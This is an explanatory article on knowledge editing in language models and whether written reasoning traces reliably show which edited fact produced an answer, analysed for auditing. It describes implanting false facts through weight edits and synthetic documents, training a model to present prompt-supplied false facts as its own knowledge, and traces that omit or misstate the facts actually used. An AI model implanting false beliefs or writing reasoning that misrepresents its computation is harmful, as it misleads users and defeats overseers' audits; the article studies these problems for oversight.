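# Does Written Reasoning Show Which Edited Fact a Language Model Used?

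## Edited facts, written reasoning and the argument that joins them

Knowledge editing changes what a language model outputs about particular facts without retraining it from scratch. A language model learns facts from its training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining for every correction is too expensive, so researchers have built methods that alter one fact, or several thousand, and try to leave everything else unchanged.

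Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. An edited model's reasoning may mention the changed fact, and readers naturally take the reasoning as a record of which edit produced the answer. People who maintain edited models have a practical reason to check whether this is correct, because a model may contain thousands of edits, any of which may be a mistake.

In this field, an edit is a deliberate change to one fact. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for edited models, represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the new object. A running example is the edit (Eddie Mathews, citizenship, United States → United Kingdom) from *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Mathews was an American baseball player, so the new fact is false. Researchers often choose false facts because they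 are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so any sign of them afterwards points to the edit.

The test question is: what is the capital of the country that Mathews was a citizen of? This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer needs two or more facts, with the object of one serving as the subject of the next. The first hop leads from Mathews to a country, which researchers call the bridge entity, and the second leads from that country to its capital. The correct answer is Washington, D.C. before the edit and London after it, although the edit changed no fact about capitals.

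A careful operator also keeps an edit log, a record, stored outside the model, of every edit made to it. The log does not show which edits affected a given answer.

### Three ways to make an edit

A weight edit changes the model's parameters. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known targeted method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The paper found that feed-forward modules in the network's middle layers do much of the recall of a fact, as the network processes the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats the weight matrix W of one such module as a lookup table that maps a key vector representing the subject to a value vector carrying the subject's properties. To insert the Mathews edit, ROME averages the module's activations over short texts that end in his name to get the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that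 makes the model complete a sentence about his citizenship with "United Kingdom", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eddie Mathews is a". Finally, it replaces W with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C summarises the keys already in use and Λ is the vector that makes W′k\* equal v\*. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is a column vector times a row vector. A later method, MEMIT, spreads large batches of edits over several layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that state the new fact is also a weight edit, but a less targeted one. None of these methods changes the prompt, so nothing in the model's input shows that an edit exists.

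An in-context edit puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. In the simplest form, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses, the operator places the edited facts before the question. A more elaborate form adds worked demonstrations. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three types, which restate the target fact, rephrase the query before stating that fact, or state a neighbouring fact that should not change. For Mathews, a demonstration of the third type might state that his teammate Hank Aaron is American. When the log is too long to fit in a prompt, a retrieval program selects the entries that resemble the question. The edit is then in the prompt as text, so the model can quote it.

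Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on many generated documents that all take the new fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas within each type, and then writes full texts, which it criticises and revises. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually for a single fact. For Mathews, the documents might include obituaries and match reports that mention his British passport in passing. Like ROME, this method changes the model's weights, but the documents supply background and consequences as well as the single association that ROME would insert. In the paper's tests, facts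 implanted this way stood up to challenge better than prompted or surgically edited ones. The drawback is that each set of facts needs a separate training run.

### How researchers test an edit

The oldest tests measure recall and containment. Meng and colleagues checked whether the edited model gives the new object when prompted with the original statement, whether it still does so when the statement is reworded, and whether an unrelated fact stays unchanged. Researchers call these properties reliability, generality and specificity, with small variations. For Mathews, the model should name the United Kingdom when asked for his citizenship in either of two phrasings, and should still name the United States for Aaron.

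Zhong and colleagues added tests of an edit's consequences. If a model has taken in a change of British prime minister, its answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores three questions separately: the edited hop (which country was Mathews a citizen of?), the unedited hop (what is the capital of the United Kingdom?) and the two-hop question that joins them. This is useful because weight-edited models often answer both single-hop questions correctly but fail the two-hop question. All three scores measure only the answers, not the reasoning the model wrote before them, and an edit that passes all three may still be hard to trace when the model misbehaves.

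### Reasoning in writing

A trace, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write traces by putting a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its working written out. They used eight such examples for most of their arithmetic tests. The models then followed the same format on new problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models without changing their weights.

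Wei and colleagues also made the early claim that a trace is "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", one that suggests how the model might have reached its answer and where the reasoning went wrong. In the same sentence they added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question, a qualification that later writers have tended to remember less well than the claim.

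Their paper has two pieces of evidence that bear on it. They read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the correct answer, and found that 48 were sound and two got there by coincidence. This checks the logic of the text, but the model may not have relied on an argument even if it is sound. The second piece of evidence is stronger. When the examples in the prompt put the working after the answer instead of before it, the gain disappeared, so the written steps were helping to produce the result on hard arithmetic. But a question about Mathews takes two recalled facts and no calculation, so a model may be able to answer it without writing any steps.

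Reasoning models produce the same kind of text, but they learn to do so through training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) distinguishes this from approaches that need no training, where a prompt asks for step-by-step work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how one open model was trained. An early version, R1-Zero, attempted each problem many times, and a program rewarded attempts for ending in the correct answer and for putting the working and the reply in separate tags. The developers placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the working grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

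The resulting model produces thinking text, which is its working, and answer text, which the user receives. For the finished R1, the developers added rewards for keeping the thinking text in one language and for giving a helpful answer. They judged helpfulness on the answer text alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but screened both texts for harmful content. This training encourages the model to write text that leads to correct answers, but no part of the reward depends on whether the thinking text lists the facts that the answer came from.

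Traces still appeal to someone who wants to know what a model is doing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as "pre-interpreted" because they are already in sentences, whereas a researcher who probes a network's activations has to work out what each pattern means. But it also points to evidence that traces often misstate the reasons for an answer.

### One edit, four outputs

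Suppose an operator has made the Mathews edit and asks for the capital. The table gives four invented outputs and what a reader can infer from each.

| Trace | Answer | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom. The capital of the United Kingdom is London. | London | The model can produce the new fact, and the stated steps lead to the answer. Whether the model needed those steps is open. |
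| None | London | Something moved the answer away from Washington. The output gives no sign of which edit did it. |
| Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom. | Washington, D.C. | The model can produce the new fact, but the answer came from somewhere else, probably the old association. |
| Mathews was a citizen of the United States. | London | The stated fact does not lead to the answer. Something the trace leaves out probably does. |

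A bare "London" shows that editing changed the answer if the operator also has the model from before the edit and that version answers "Washington". If the log contains only one edit, that edit must be responsible. With a thousand edits, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used, since the log might also contain (United States, capital, Washington, D.C. → London), which gives the same answer by a different path.

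Wrong answers are harder to diagnose when the model writes no reasoning. Yao and colleagues put the Mathews question to models edited by several methods and had them answer directly. The model edited with their own method, CaKE, answered London. The others answered Moscow (MEMIT), Birmingham (AlphaEdit, another targeted weight edit) and "not known" (LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning). The answer Birmingham doesn't show which hop failed. The model may have found the right country and then the wrong city, or it may have meant Birmingham, Alabama. To learn more, Yao and colleagues had to look inside the networks, where they found that the signal for the bridge entity at the end of the question was weaker after the MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits than after CaKE. Most operators cannot run that analysis on each complaint, but a written first step would, on its face, have shown them which hop went wrong.

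Researchers have observed failures like the trace that names the United Kingdom but ends in Washington. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports models whose older associations override a new fact in the prompt. For example, "Houston" still follows from "NASA" despite an explicit edit. A reader can see this kind of failure because the text and the answer disagree.

An output that says Mathews was American and then answers London is also visibly wrong, but a test that grades only answers will pass it. *PokeMQA* (2023) proposes a stricter score, which counts a multi-hop question as solved only if every intermediate answer in the written path matches the correct path. The output fails under that rule, but the rule does not show where London came from. The Mathews edit may have influenced the answer through the weights while the text repeated the older fact. If the log holds the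 edit that makes London the capital of the United States, the trace may instead be accurate but omit its second step.

The output in the first row is the hardest to judge because nothing in it looks wrong. A working edit would produce exactly this output, but so could a model that reached London some other way and then filled in a suitable explanation.

### The audit argument

Recent editing papers express the hope, usually in a sentence or two, that written reasoning makes edits accountable. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train a model to reason over edits that a retrieval program supplies. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on most of their benchmarks and write that reasoning through traces "ensures that the entire process remains fully interpretable".

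For a trace to serve as an audit record, three conditions have to hold:

1. A fact that was used gets mentioned.
2. A fact that is mentioned was used.
3. A reader can match the mention to a particular entry in the edit log.

A trace mentions an edit if it states the edited fact, in any wording, and the model used the edit if its answer depended on that fact. For an edit e and a question q, let M(e, q) be true when the trace mentions e and U(e, q) be true when the model used e. An auditor wants M and U to imply each other, so that the trace mentions exactly the edits the model used. In practice, each implication will be measured as a rate: the share of used edits that the trace mentions, and the share of mentioned edits that the model used. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that recited the entire log before every answer would mention every edit it used,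 but its traces would not show which ones those were.

The natural test of whether an answer depends on an edit is to withdraw the edit, ask again and see whether the answer changes. This works for the Mathews edit on its own. It fails if the log also holds the edit that makes London the American capital. Without the Mathews edit, the model can go from Mathews to the United States to London, so the answer stays the same even though the original path ran through the United Kingdom. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model didn't use the edited fact.

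Matching a mention to the log is almost a clerical task for in-context edits, because the edit is a line of text that the model can repeat. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They counted those responses as failures because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, and they then trained it out of this habit, which an auditor would want to keep. With weight edits and synthetic documents, the prompt contains no such text for the model to cite. "Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom" reads the same whether the model got it from an edit or from ordinary training. If the log contains separate edits to his citizenship, birthplace and national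 team, a loose phrase such as "Mathews, who was British" could also match more than one of them.

If the conditions hold, the auditor can quickly find the edit behind a wrong answer. Suppose a user complains that the model gave London for Mathews. The trace states that he was a British citizen, and the log shows who entered that edit and when, so the auditor checks one entry instead of thousands. But if the model sometimes mentions edited facts it didn't use, the auditor may blame a harmless edit. If it sometimes uses edited facts without mentioning them, a trace that mentions no edits doesn't rule any out, and the auditor has to search the whole log.

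A bad edit is easy to remove from a prompt but harder to remove from a model's weights. An operator who saved ROME's update can subtract it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that even without such a record, the update's rank-one pattern can help to identify the layer that ROME changed, and the altered matrix can help to identify the relation. This technique doesn't identify which earlier answers the false citizenship affected. To find those answers, the operator would search stored traces for mentions of the citizenship, and the search is complete only if every edit the model used appears in them.

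Checking whether an update took effect relies mostly on the assumption that the model used the facts it mentioned. An operator who corrects a drug dosage, for example, wants the model to use the new figure, not just recite it. The trace that names the United Kingdom and then answers Washington only recites the new fact, but an operator who read only the thinking text would conclude that the update had worked.

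Fu and colleagues write the edited model as g(h(e, q)), where h turns the edit e and the question q into a reasoning chain and g turns the chain into an answer. Their argument would be secure if the chain were g's only input, because the edit could then affect the answer only through the written text, and an omission would be difficult to hide. But each token of a language model's answer can draw on everything before it, so the edit in the prompt can influence the answer directly as well as through the chain. Their training does not prevent this direct influence. They kept a generated chain if its final answer matched the answer in the dataset or in a reference source, and they later rewarded correct answers and format, including the presence of words such as "step" or "knowledge". A chain that named the old country and still concluded with London would pass the answer check. Their benchmark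 scores are good evidence that the model applies edits, but their statement about interpretability needs other evidence.

### Adherence and faithfulness

Part of the confusion comes from the word "faithful", which has two meanings. In research on text generation, an output has traditionally counted as faithful if the input supports it, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In research on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process behind the prediction. Editing papers tend to follow the older usage. Wu and colleagues, for instance, set out to make models "faithful to new knowledge", meaning that the reasoning should be consistent with the edit.

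Adherence is agreement between the trace and the supplied facts, while faithfulness is agreement between the trace and the computation that produced the answer. Plausibility, a third property, is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction about reoffending along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the model reached its prediction may be the worst outcome.

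The Mathews question shows how a trace can adhere to an edit without being faithful. Suppose the prompt contains the edit, and the model's training data happened to include the finished answer, "the capital of Mathews's country: London", so the question triggers London directly. The model still writes that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom, because the prompt supplies that sentence and the format calls for a first step. The trace adheres fully to the edit but is unfaithful, because the step it reports played no part in producing the answer.

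Another model might ignore the prompt, recall that Mathews was American and that the American capital is Washington, write down both steps and answer Washington. The model does not adhere to the edit, so the edit has no value, but the trace is faithful, and an auditor can learn from it that the update failed at the first hop. Under a score that compares the written path with the correct one, as the PokeMQA rule does, the model with the leaked answer gets full marks and this one gets none. That ranking may be reasonable for judging an editing method, but it should be reversed for judging whether traces can be trusted as records.

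The first two audit conditions are claims about faithfulness, restricted to the facts in the log. High adherence does not establish either condition, but it makes the traces more persuasive because they contain the sentence the auditor hoped to find.

Adherence is also far easier to measure than faithfulness. A program can compare the trace with the edit and count matches, but nobody can observe a model's decision process that directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and validating the measures is still an open problem. For most of these measures, the researcher alters the written chain, the input or the model's parameters and observes whether the answer or the text changes. Edits suit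 this approach unusually well because the researcher knows exactly what changed and can reverse it.

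## MeLLo and EditCoT: reasoning checked against a store of edits

Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged and keep the new facts in a separate store. The model reasons in short steps, and an ordinary program looks up each step in the store and shows the model what it finds. The program can save a list of what it retrieves, which gives an auditor firmer evidence than the model's own text. Zhong and colleagues published the first of these methods, MeLLo, in the same 2023 paper as the MQuAKE benchmark.

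### How MQuAKE tests edits

The benchmark's facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Zhong and colleagues chose 37 relations, such as citizenship and capital, kept the most common entities, and linked triples into chains of two, three or four. They dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall. They then changed one or more facts in each chain, followed the altered chain to its new answer, and had GPT-3.5 phrase the chain as a question in three ways. An edited model passes a case if it answers any of the three versions correctly. That rule is lenient, and *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports the share of individual questions answered correctly.

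The larger part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, has more than 9,000 cases with invented edits. Most later papers use a subset of 3,000, which originally had 1,000 cases of each length. The other part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases, drawn from only 96 distinct edits that reflect real changes, such as a new prime minister.

In an early version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-J correctly answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.6% after ROME edited it, although it recalled the edited facts well. Prompting the edited models to reason step by step raised their scores somewhat, but left them far below the unedited model. This is a little surprising, since we might expect a model that can state both facts separately to answer the question once it writes the first one down.

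A newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, did no better. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), it wrote out its reasoning on 300 MQuAKE questions, and its accuracy fell from 61.0% before MEMIT edits to 3.7% after them. Researchers still use MQuAKE to find out where such failures begin. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* separates 240 two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop from 359 with the edit in the second.

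Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that many cases interfere with one another. When a tester applies the edits from all 3,000 cases of the common subset at once, 998 cases contain a hop that another case's edit has changed, but their answer keys don't reflect the change. A method is then marked wrong for applying an edit that is in the store. Two edits even contradict each other, with one naming Nintendo as the maker of the Ford Mustang and the other naming Fiat. In another 672 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out a necessary link. The MQuAKE team has since released a second version of the subset that removes the clashes between edits, though not the incomplete questions.

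### MeLLo's loop

MeLLo uses an unedited model and a store that holds each edit as a sentence. A few worked examples in the prompt show the format. Given a question, the model writes a sub-question and a tentative answer from its own knowledge. The program then pauses the model and uses Contriever, a model that turns sentences into vectors, to find the stored edit whose vector is closest to the sub-question's. It pastes that edit into the text, and the model writes whether the edit contradicts its tentative answer. If it does, the model should adopt the edited object; otherwise it should keep its own answer. The next sub-question starts from the result. Later papers that follow the official settings allow four rounds.

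For the Mathews question, with the citizenship edit in the store among other edits, MeLLo's log would look roughly like this:

| Line | Writer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | Model | Which country was Eddie Mathews a citizen of? |
| Tentative answer | Model | The United States |
| Retrieved fact | Program | Eddie Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom |
| Check | Model | Contradicts; the intermediate answer is the United Kingdom |
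| Second sub-question | Model | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? |
| Tentative answer | Model | London |
| Retrieved fact | Program | The capital of Norway is Bergen |
| Check | Model | Does not contradict; the intermediate answer is London |
| Final answer | Model | London |

The line about Norway appears because MeLLo always retrieves the closest edit, however loosely related, and leaves the model to reject it. The log's fixed format also makes it easy to grade by program. The path score in *PokeMQA* depends on this format and works only for methods that split a question into successive sub-questions.

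In 2023 MeLLo far outperformed methods that edit a model's weights, and it did best with the largest model in the study, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Its weakness is that many later models follow its format poorly.

### Rewriting a draft, or planning with blanks

EditCoT tried to avoid relying on that format and on questions that divide neatly into triples. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, let the model reason in its own way first and correct the result afterwards. The unedited model gives a direct answer and then writes a chain of thought to go with it. For the question about Mathews, it would answer "Washington" and then write that he was an American citizen and that the American capital is Washington.

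The program searches the store with each line of this draft. When it finds an edit, the model classifies the edit as contradicting, supporting or unrelated to the draft. If the edit contradicts the draft, a second model rewrites the whole chain to fit the new fact. Wang and colleagues made this editor by fine-tuning a copy of the first model on a few hundred examples of corrected chains. The program then searches again with the new chain, so each pass deals with one edit. At the end, the original model receives the question and the finished chain, with an instruction to answer from the chain instead of its own knowledge.

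Wang and colleagues ask for the answer before the reasoning because they want a complete chain to edit and don't mind if the answer is out of date. This order matters for an audit because it makes the draft a justification written after the answer, which shouldn't be read as a record of how the model reached Washington.

On the 3,000-case subset with Llama-3-8B, EditCoT solved 35.4% of cases and MeLLo 10.0%. The difference was larger on multiple-choice questions about changes in Chinese law, where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.3% with EditCoT and 6.7% with MeLLo. Without the contradiction check, EditCoT's score with Llama on a 300-case sample of MQuAKE fell from 40.3% to 32.3%, because irrelevant edits got into the chain.

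The same group then argued that both methods share a deeper problem: a surprising fact makes the model abandon its plan. Suppose the store holds an edit that makes the physicist Hendrik Lorentz the author of Shakespeare's First Folio. The model should next ask about Lorentz's citizenship, but it may try to correct the claim instead. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the relations in each chain before and after editing. An edit doesn't change the relations, so the two lists should match. Their similarity was 0.34 for MeLLo and 0.61 for EditCoT, where 1 means identical.

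Their remedy, DecKER, has the model write its plan before it sees any edit. The plan contains numbered blanks in place of names, along with a note of what type of thing belongs in each. For Mathews it would read: Mathews was a citizen of [blank 1, a country]; the capital of [blank 1] is [the answer, a city]. The program then works through the blanks in order. It searches the store with each step and looks at the similarity scores S of the two best matches, d₁ and d₂. It applies two tests:

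S(d₁) > 1.5 and S(d₁) − S(d₂) > 0.1

If both hold, the program treats the step as edited, and if both fail, as unedited. If they disagree, the model decides. The program copies the new object into the blank for an edited step, and the model fills the blank from memory for an unedited one.

One of the paper's examples asks for the occupation of the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters*. The best match in the store for the first blank is an edit about the author of *Ball Four*, with a score of 1.28 against 1.22 for the runner-up. Both tests fail, so the model fills in Anton Chekhov. The second search finds an edit that changes Chekhov's spouse to Frederick IV, with scores of 1.80 and 1.65, and the program fills in that name. The third search finds that Frederick IV is a watercolourist, and the program fills that in as the answer.

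DecKER lost the least accuracy after editing. On the same 300 questions, its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 47.3%, while EditCoT's fell from 61.0% to 25.0% and MeLLo's from 55.0% to 6.0%. DecKER uses the same plan before and after the edit, so its perfect plan-similarity score of 1 is uninformative.

### Scores in later comparisons

The table gives the share of cases each method solved in Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison. The first three columns use the corrected 3,000-case set, and the last uses a sample of 300. DecKER appears in its basic form, which writes a single plan.

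| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 6.8% | 6.6% | not tested | not tested |
| MeLLo | 11.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| EditCoT | 36.0% | 26.2% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| DecKER | 57.8% | 42.1% | 50.8% | 69.7% |

MeLLo no longer has a large lead over weight editing, and with one of the Qwen models it does worse than MEMIT. It also does poorly with a bigger model. In the EditCoT paper, Wang and colleagues got 15.0% from MeLLo with GPT-4o, which had trouble keeping to the prompt's format. DecKER leads in the table, but on the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, EditCoT beat it with the smaller Qwen model, by 74.5% to 67.7%.

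MeLLo's results on the repaired benchmark are similar. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, Zhong, Lu and colleagues measured 14.6% for MeLLo and 57.4% for GWalk, a simple method of their own. GWalk stores edits as triples and looks for a matching subject, then a matching relation, so it is less likely to retrieve an edit that only sounds similar. Correcting the benchmark barely changed MeLLo's score but raised GWalk's by 21 points, which suggests that the old answer key understated the better method's accuracy.

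MeLLo is now used mainly as a baseline. TRACK, a newer benchmark that grades reasoning as well as answers, also tests it. Reason-KE and Reason-KE++ drop the repeated lookups and train the model to state the edit it applies. All the models in these comparisons are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform with the same prompts, though the structure of the logs does not depend on the model.

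### What the logs prove

Each log contains lines written by the program and lines written by the model. The program's lines record what it retrieved and are as reliable as any other software log. The model's lines, including any statement that a fact contradicts the tentative answer, are ordinary generated text and may be wrong about what the model did.

The program's lines alone provide much of what an audit needs. The model is unedited, so an edit in the store can influence an answer only if the program retrieves it. If R(q) is the set of edits that the program retrieved for question q, then any edit the model used must be in R(q). Four rounds of MeLLo retrieve at most four edits, so an auditor investigating a wrong answer has at most four entries to check, even if the store holds several thousand. If the program saves each entry's number, the auditor can match the entries to the edit log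 without interpretation. The first and third audit conditions therefore hold for the retrieval log, whatever the model writes.

The second condition doesn't follow, because the program may retrieve an edit that the model never uses. The Norwegian capital in the Mathews log is a harmless example. Even relevant edits may have no effect. Zhong and colleagues found that MeLLo correctly answered 73.1% of the questions for which it had retrieved every necessary edit. On the rest, the model either didn't apply the edits or failed at some other hop.

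MeLLo's tentative answers provide some evidence that the model used an edit, which an ordinary trace lacks. In the Mathews log, the model first writes "the United States", the program adds one retrieved sentence, and the model then writes "the United Kingdom". The retrieved sentence is the obvious cause of the change. This is good evidence about the intermediate answer, but it doesn't establish that the final answer depended on the intermediate one. When the tentative answer already agrees with the edit, it provides no such evidence. Such agreement can easily occur with MQuAKE-T, since a model trained after a real change may give the new fact without the store.

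EditCoT's final prompt contains the question and the written chain but no edits, so an edit can affect the answer only by changing the chain. In the design by Fu and colleagues, an edit can also affect the answer without going through the chain. EditCoT's model may still ignore the chain and answer from memory, so Wang and colleagues added the instruction to rely on the chain.

DecKER's log comes closest to recording use itself. If the edited hop is the last one, as with the watercolourist, the program writes the answer without the model. If the edited hop comes earlier, the program inserts the new entity and the model completes a later blank, which for Mathews would be "the capital of the United Kingdom is". The model's answer then very likely depends on the edit, but the log doesn't prove it. The link is this clear only because the program, rather than the model, decides to use the edit.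 DecKER's log is therefore evidence of what the program did, but not much evidence of whether a model can report what it did itself.

### How errors appear in the log

A model can write that a retrieved edit contradicts its answer and still keep that answer. Wang and colleagues show a MeLLo log for a question about the capital of the country where the author of *Harry Potter* is a citizen. An edit in the store names the Belgian playwright Maurice Maeterlinck as the author, so the answer should be Brussels. The program retrieved this edit, and the model wrote that it contradicted the tentative answer but still gave J.K. Rowling as the intermediate answer. Two steps later, the program retrieved an edit that makes Angri the capital of the United Kingdom. The model again wrote that the edit contradicted its answer, but kept London.

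An auditor who searched this log for the word "contradicts" would count two applied edits, but the model applied neither. A better check is to compare each intermediate answer with the object of the retrieved edit, which a program can do without interpreting the model's wording. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes some models tend to reject outside information that conflicts with their own.

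Wrong retrievals do more damage when the contradiction check also fails. In another example, the question is which sport is associated with John Farrell's employer, which an edit has changed from the Boston Red Sox to FC Groningen, a football club. EditCoT's first rewrite correctly concluded that the sport was football. The program then searched with the line about Groningen and retrieved an edit that gives baseball as the sport of a different club, AGOVV Apeldoorn. The model wrongly classified this as a contradiction, and the editor produced a chain in which Farrell manages Apeldoorn and the sport is baseball.

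Baseball was also the answer before the edit, so someone who saw only the answer would probably conclude that the Farrell edit had never taken effect. The final chain is also misleading, because it states a fact about Farrell that matches no entry in the edit log. The cause is visible only in the full sequence of drafts and retrievals, so an operator who keeps just the last chain cannot find it. Wang and colleagues found one or two such double failures among the roughly 200 outputs they read.

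More often, the error was in the model's first draft. One question asks where the sport of the Slovenian club NK Nafta Lendava originated, and the store contains an edit stating that football began in Hong Kong. The draft gave the club's location but not the origin of football, so the program searched with the wrong lines and retrieved nothing. The empty retrieval log correctly shows that no edit influenced the answer, but not which edit should have influenced it. To find that edit, an auditor has to work out the missing step and search the store for it.

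## Reason-KE and Reason-KE++: models trained to state the edit they apply

MeLLo and EditCoT stop the model repeatedly so that a program can search a store of edits. With Reason-KE, the operator puts the edits in the prompt, and the model writes one uninterrupted trace that picks out the relevant ones and reasons to an answer. This is faster, but the model now selects the edits itself, so no program records the selection. An auditor still knows which facts the prompt contained (only a handful in the published tests), but has to rely on the trace to learn which of them the model used.

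### Four stages in one pass

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MQuAKE questions. Each trace has four stages, in which the model acknowledges the updated facts, judges whether each one is relevant to the question, decides whether to apply or ignore it, and reasons from the facts it has kept. To teach the model to ignore facts, they added two or four distractors (edits unrelated to the question) to a tenth of the training prompts.

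Reason-KE answered 90.2% of questions correctly on the 3,000-case subset of MQuAKE, averaged over prompts with zero, two and four distractors. EditCoT scored 43.1%, and MeLLo scored 38.7% even though it used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version that gives only the answer. Without distractors, it scored 92.0%, against 93.8% for the full method. A model of this size can therefore answer most of these questions without writing anything, so a trace could be correct in every line and still contribute nothing to the answer. With four distractors, the answer-only version fell to 38.4%, while the full method scored 87.5%. Writing evidently helps the model separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and removing the apply-or-ignore stage hurt performance more than removing any other single stage. But because the two versions were trained separately, comparing them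 doesn't establish that the full model's answer to a particular question depended on its trace.

The benchmark also makes it easy to copy an answer, because in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases the final answer is the new object of one of the supplied facts. Reason-KE scored about 97% on these cases with or without distractors, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't rely on the leaked answers. But their overall scores imply that on the other 1,148 cases, accuracy fell from about 89% to about 73% when the prompt contained four distractors. Those questions may be harder for other reasons, but leaked answers probably helped, and a trace wouldn't necessarily show that the model copied one.

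### The Volkswagen Caddy

One of the published examples asks where the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, a small van, has its headquarters. The prompt contains three edits: NASA produces the Caddy, and SpaceX produces both the Ford Taunus V4 engine and the Tu-2, a Soviet bomber. The correct answer is Washington, D.C. Reason-KE's output, in summary, was:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The update makes NASA the producer of the Caddy. |
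| Judge relevance | The question asks about the manufacturer, so NASA's headquarters is relevant. |
| Apply or ignore | Apply the new manufacturer. |
| Reason | NASA's headquarters is in Houston, Texas. |
| Answer | Houston |

The model chose the right edit and applied it, but it gave the wrong location for NASA's headquarters, a fact none of the edits changed. A reader can quickly find the wrong line and see that the edit didn't cause the error.

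The wrong answer, Houston, is good evidence that the model used the edit it mentioned. Without the edit, the question leads to Volkswagen in Germany, and Houston would be a very strange answer. In their paper on Reason-KE++, Wu and colleagues nevertheless present the error as a failure of faithfulness in which an old association overrides the new fact.

The trace does not support the charge of unfaithfulness in either sense of the word. It adheres to the supplied facts, since it contradicts none of them. It may also be faithful to the model's computation, because its steps lead directly to the answer the model gave. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls an accurate record of flawed reasoning "faithful yet incorrect". Nobody tested whether this trace fits that category, but nothing in it suggests that it doesn't.

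Wu and colleagues use the word in something close to the adherence sense, but extend it to every fact in the correct chain, not only the supplied ones. "Factual error" would be a better description. In their other example, which is a real failure of adherence, a model ignores an update that names Alan Moore and falls back on its older association between Stan Lee and Iron Man.

Reason-KE++ answered the Caddy question correctly, which Wu and colleagues credit to the model explicitly dividing the question into parts. However, the Reason-KE trace had already separated the manufacturer from the headquarters. The two models were also trained differently, so one pair of outputs can't show why only one of them recalled the right city.

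### A reward for the expected steps

Reason-KE++ reduces the four stages to three and puts each between its own tags. The model acknowledges the update, decomposes the question into numbered sub-questions, and then acts by answering them in order. It marks each sub-answer so a program can find it. For the Mathews question, the first sub-question would be which country he was a citizen of, and the second would be what that country's capital is.

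Training begins with 718 worked examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a template. The template's example asks for the capital of the state where Roblin Park is located, and supplies an edit that puts the park in New South Wales. The first sub-answer cites that edit by its number in the prompt. The second, Sydney, comes with a note that no supplied fact was relevant. Such citations would be nearly ideal for an audit, because the number links the step to a log entry. But the later training doesn't reward them, and in the Caddy example the model referred only to "the updated information".

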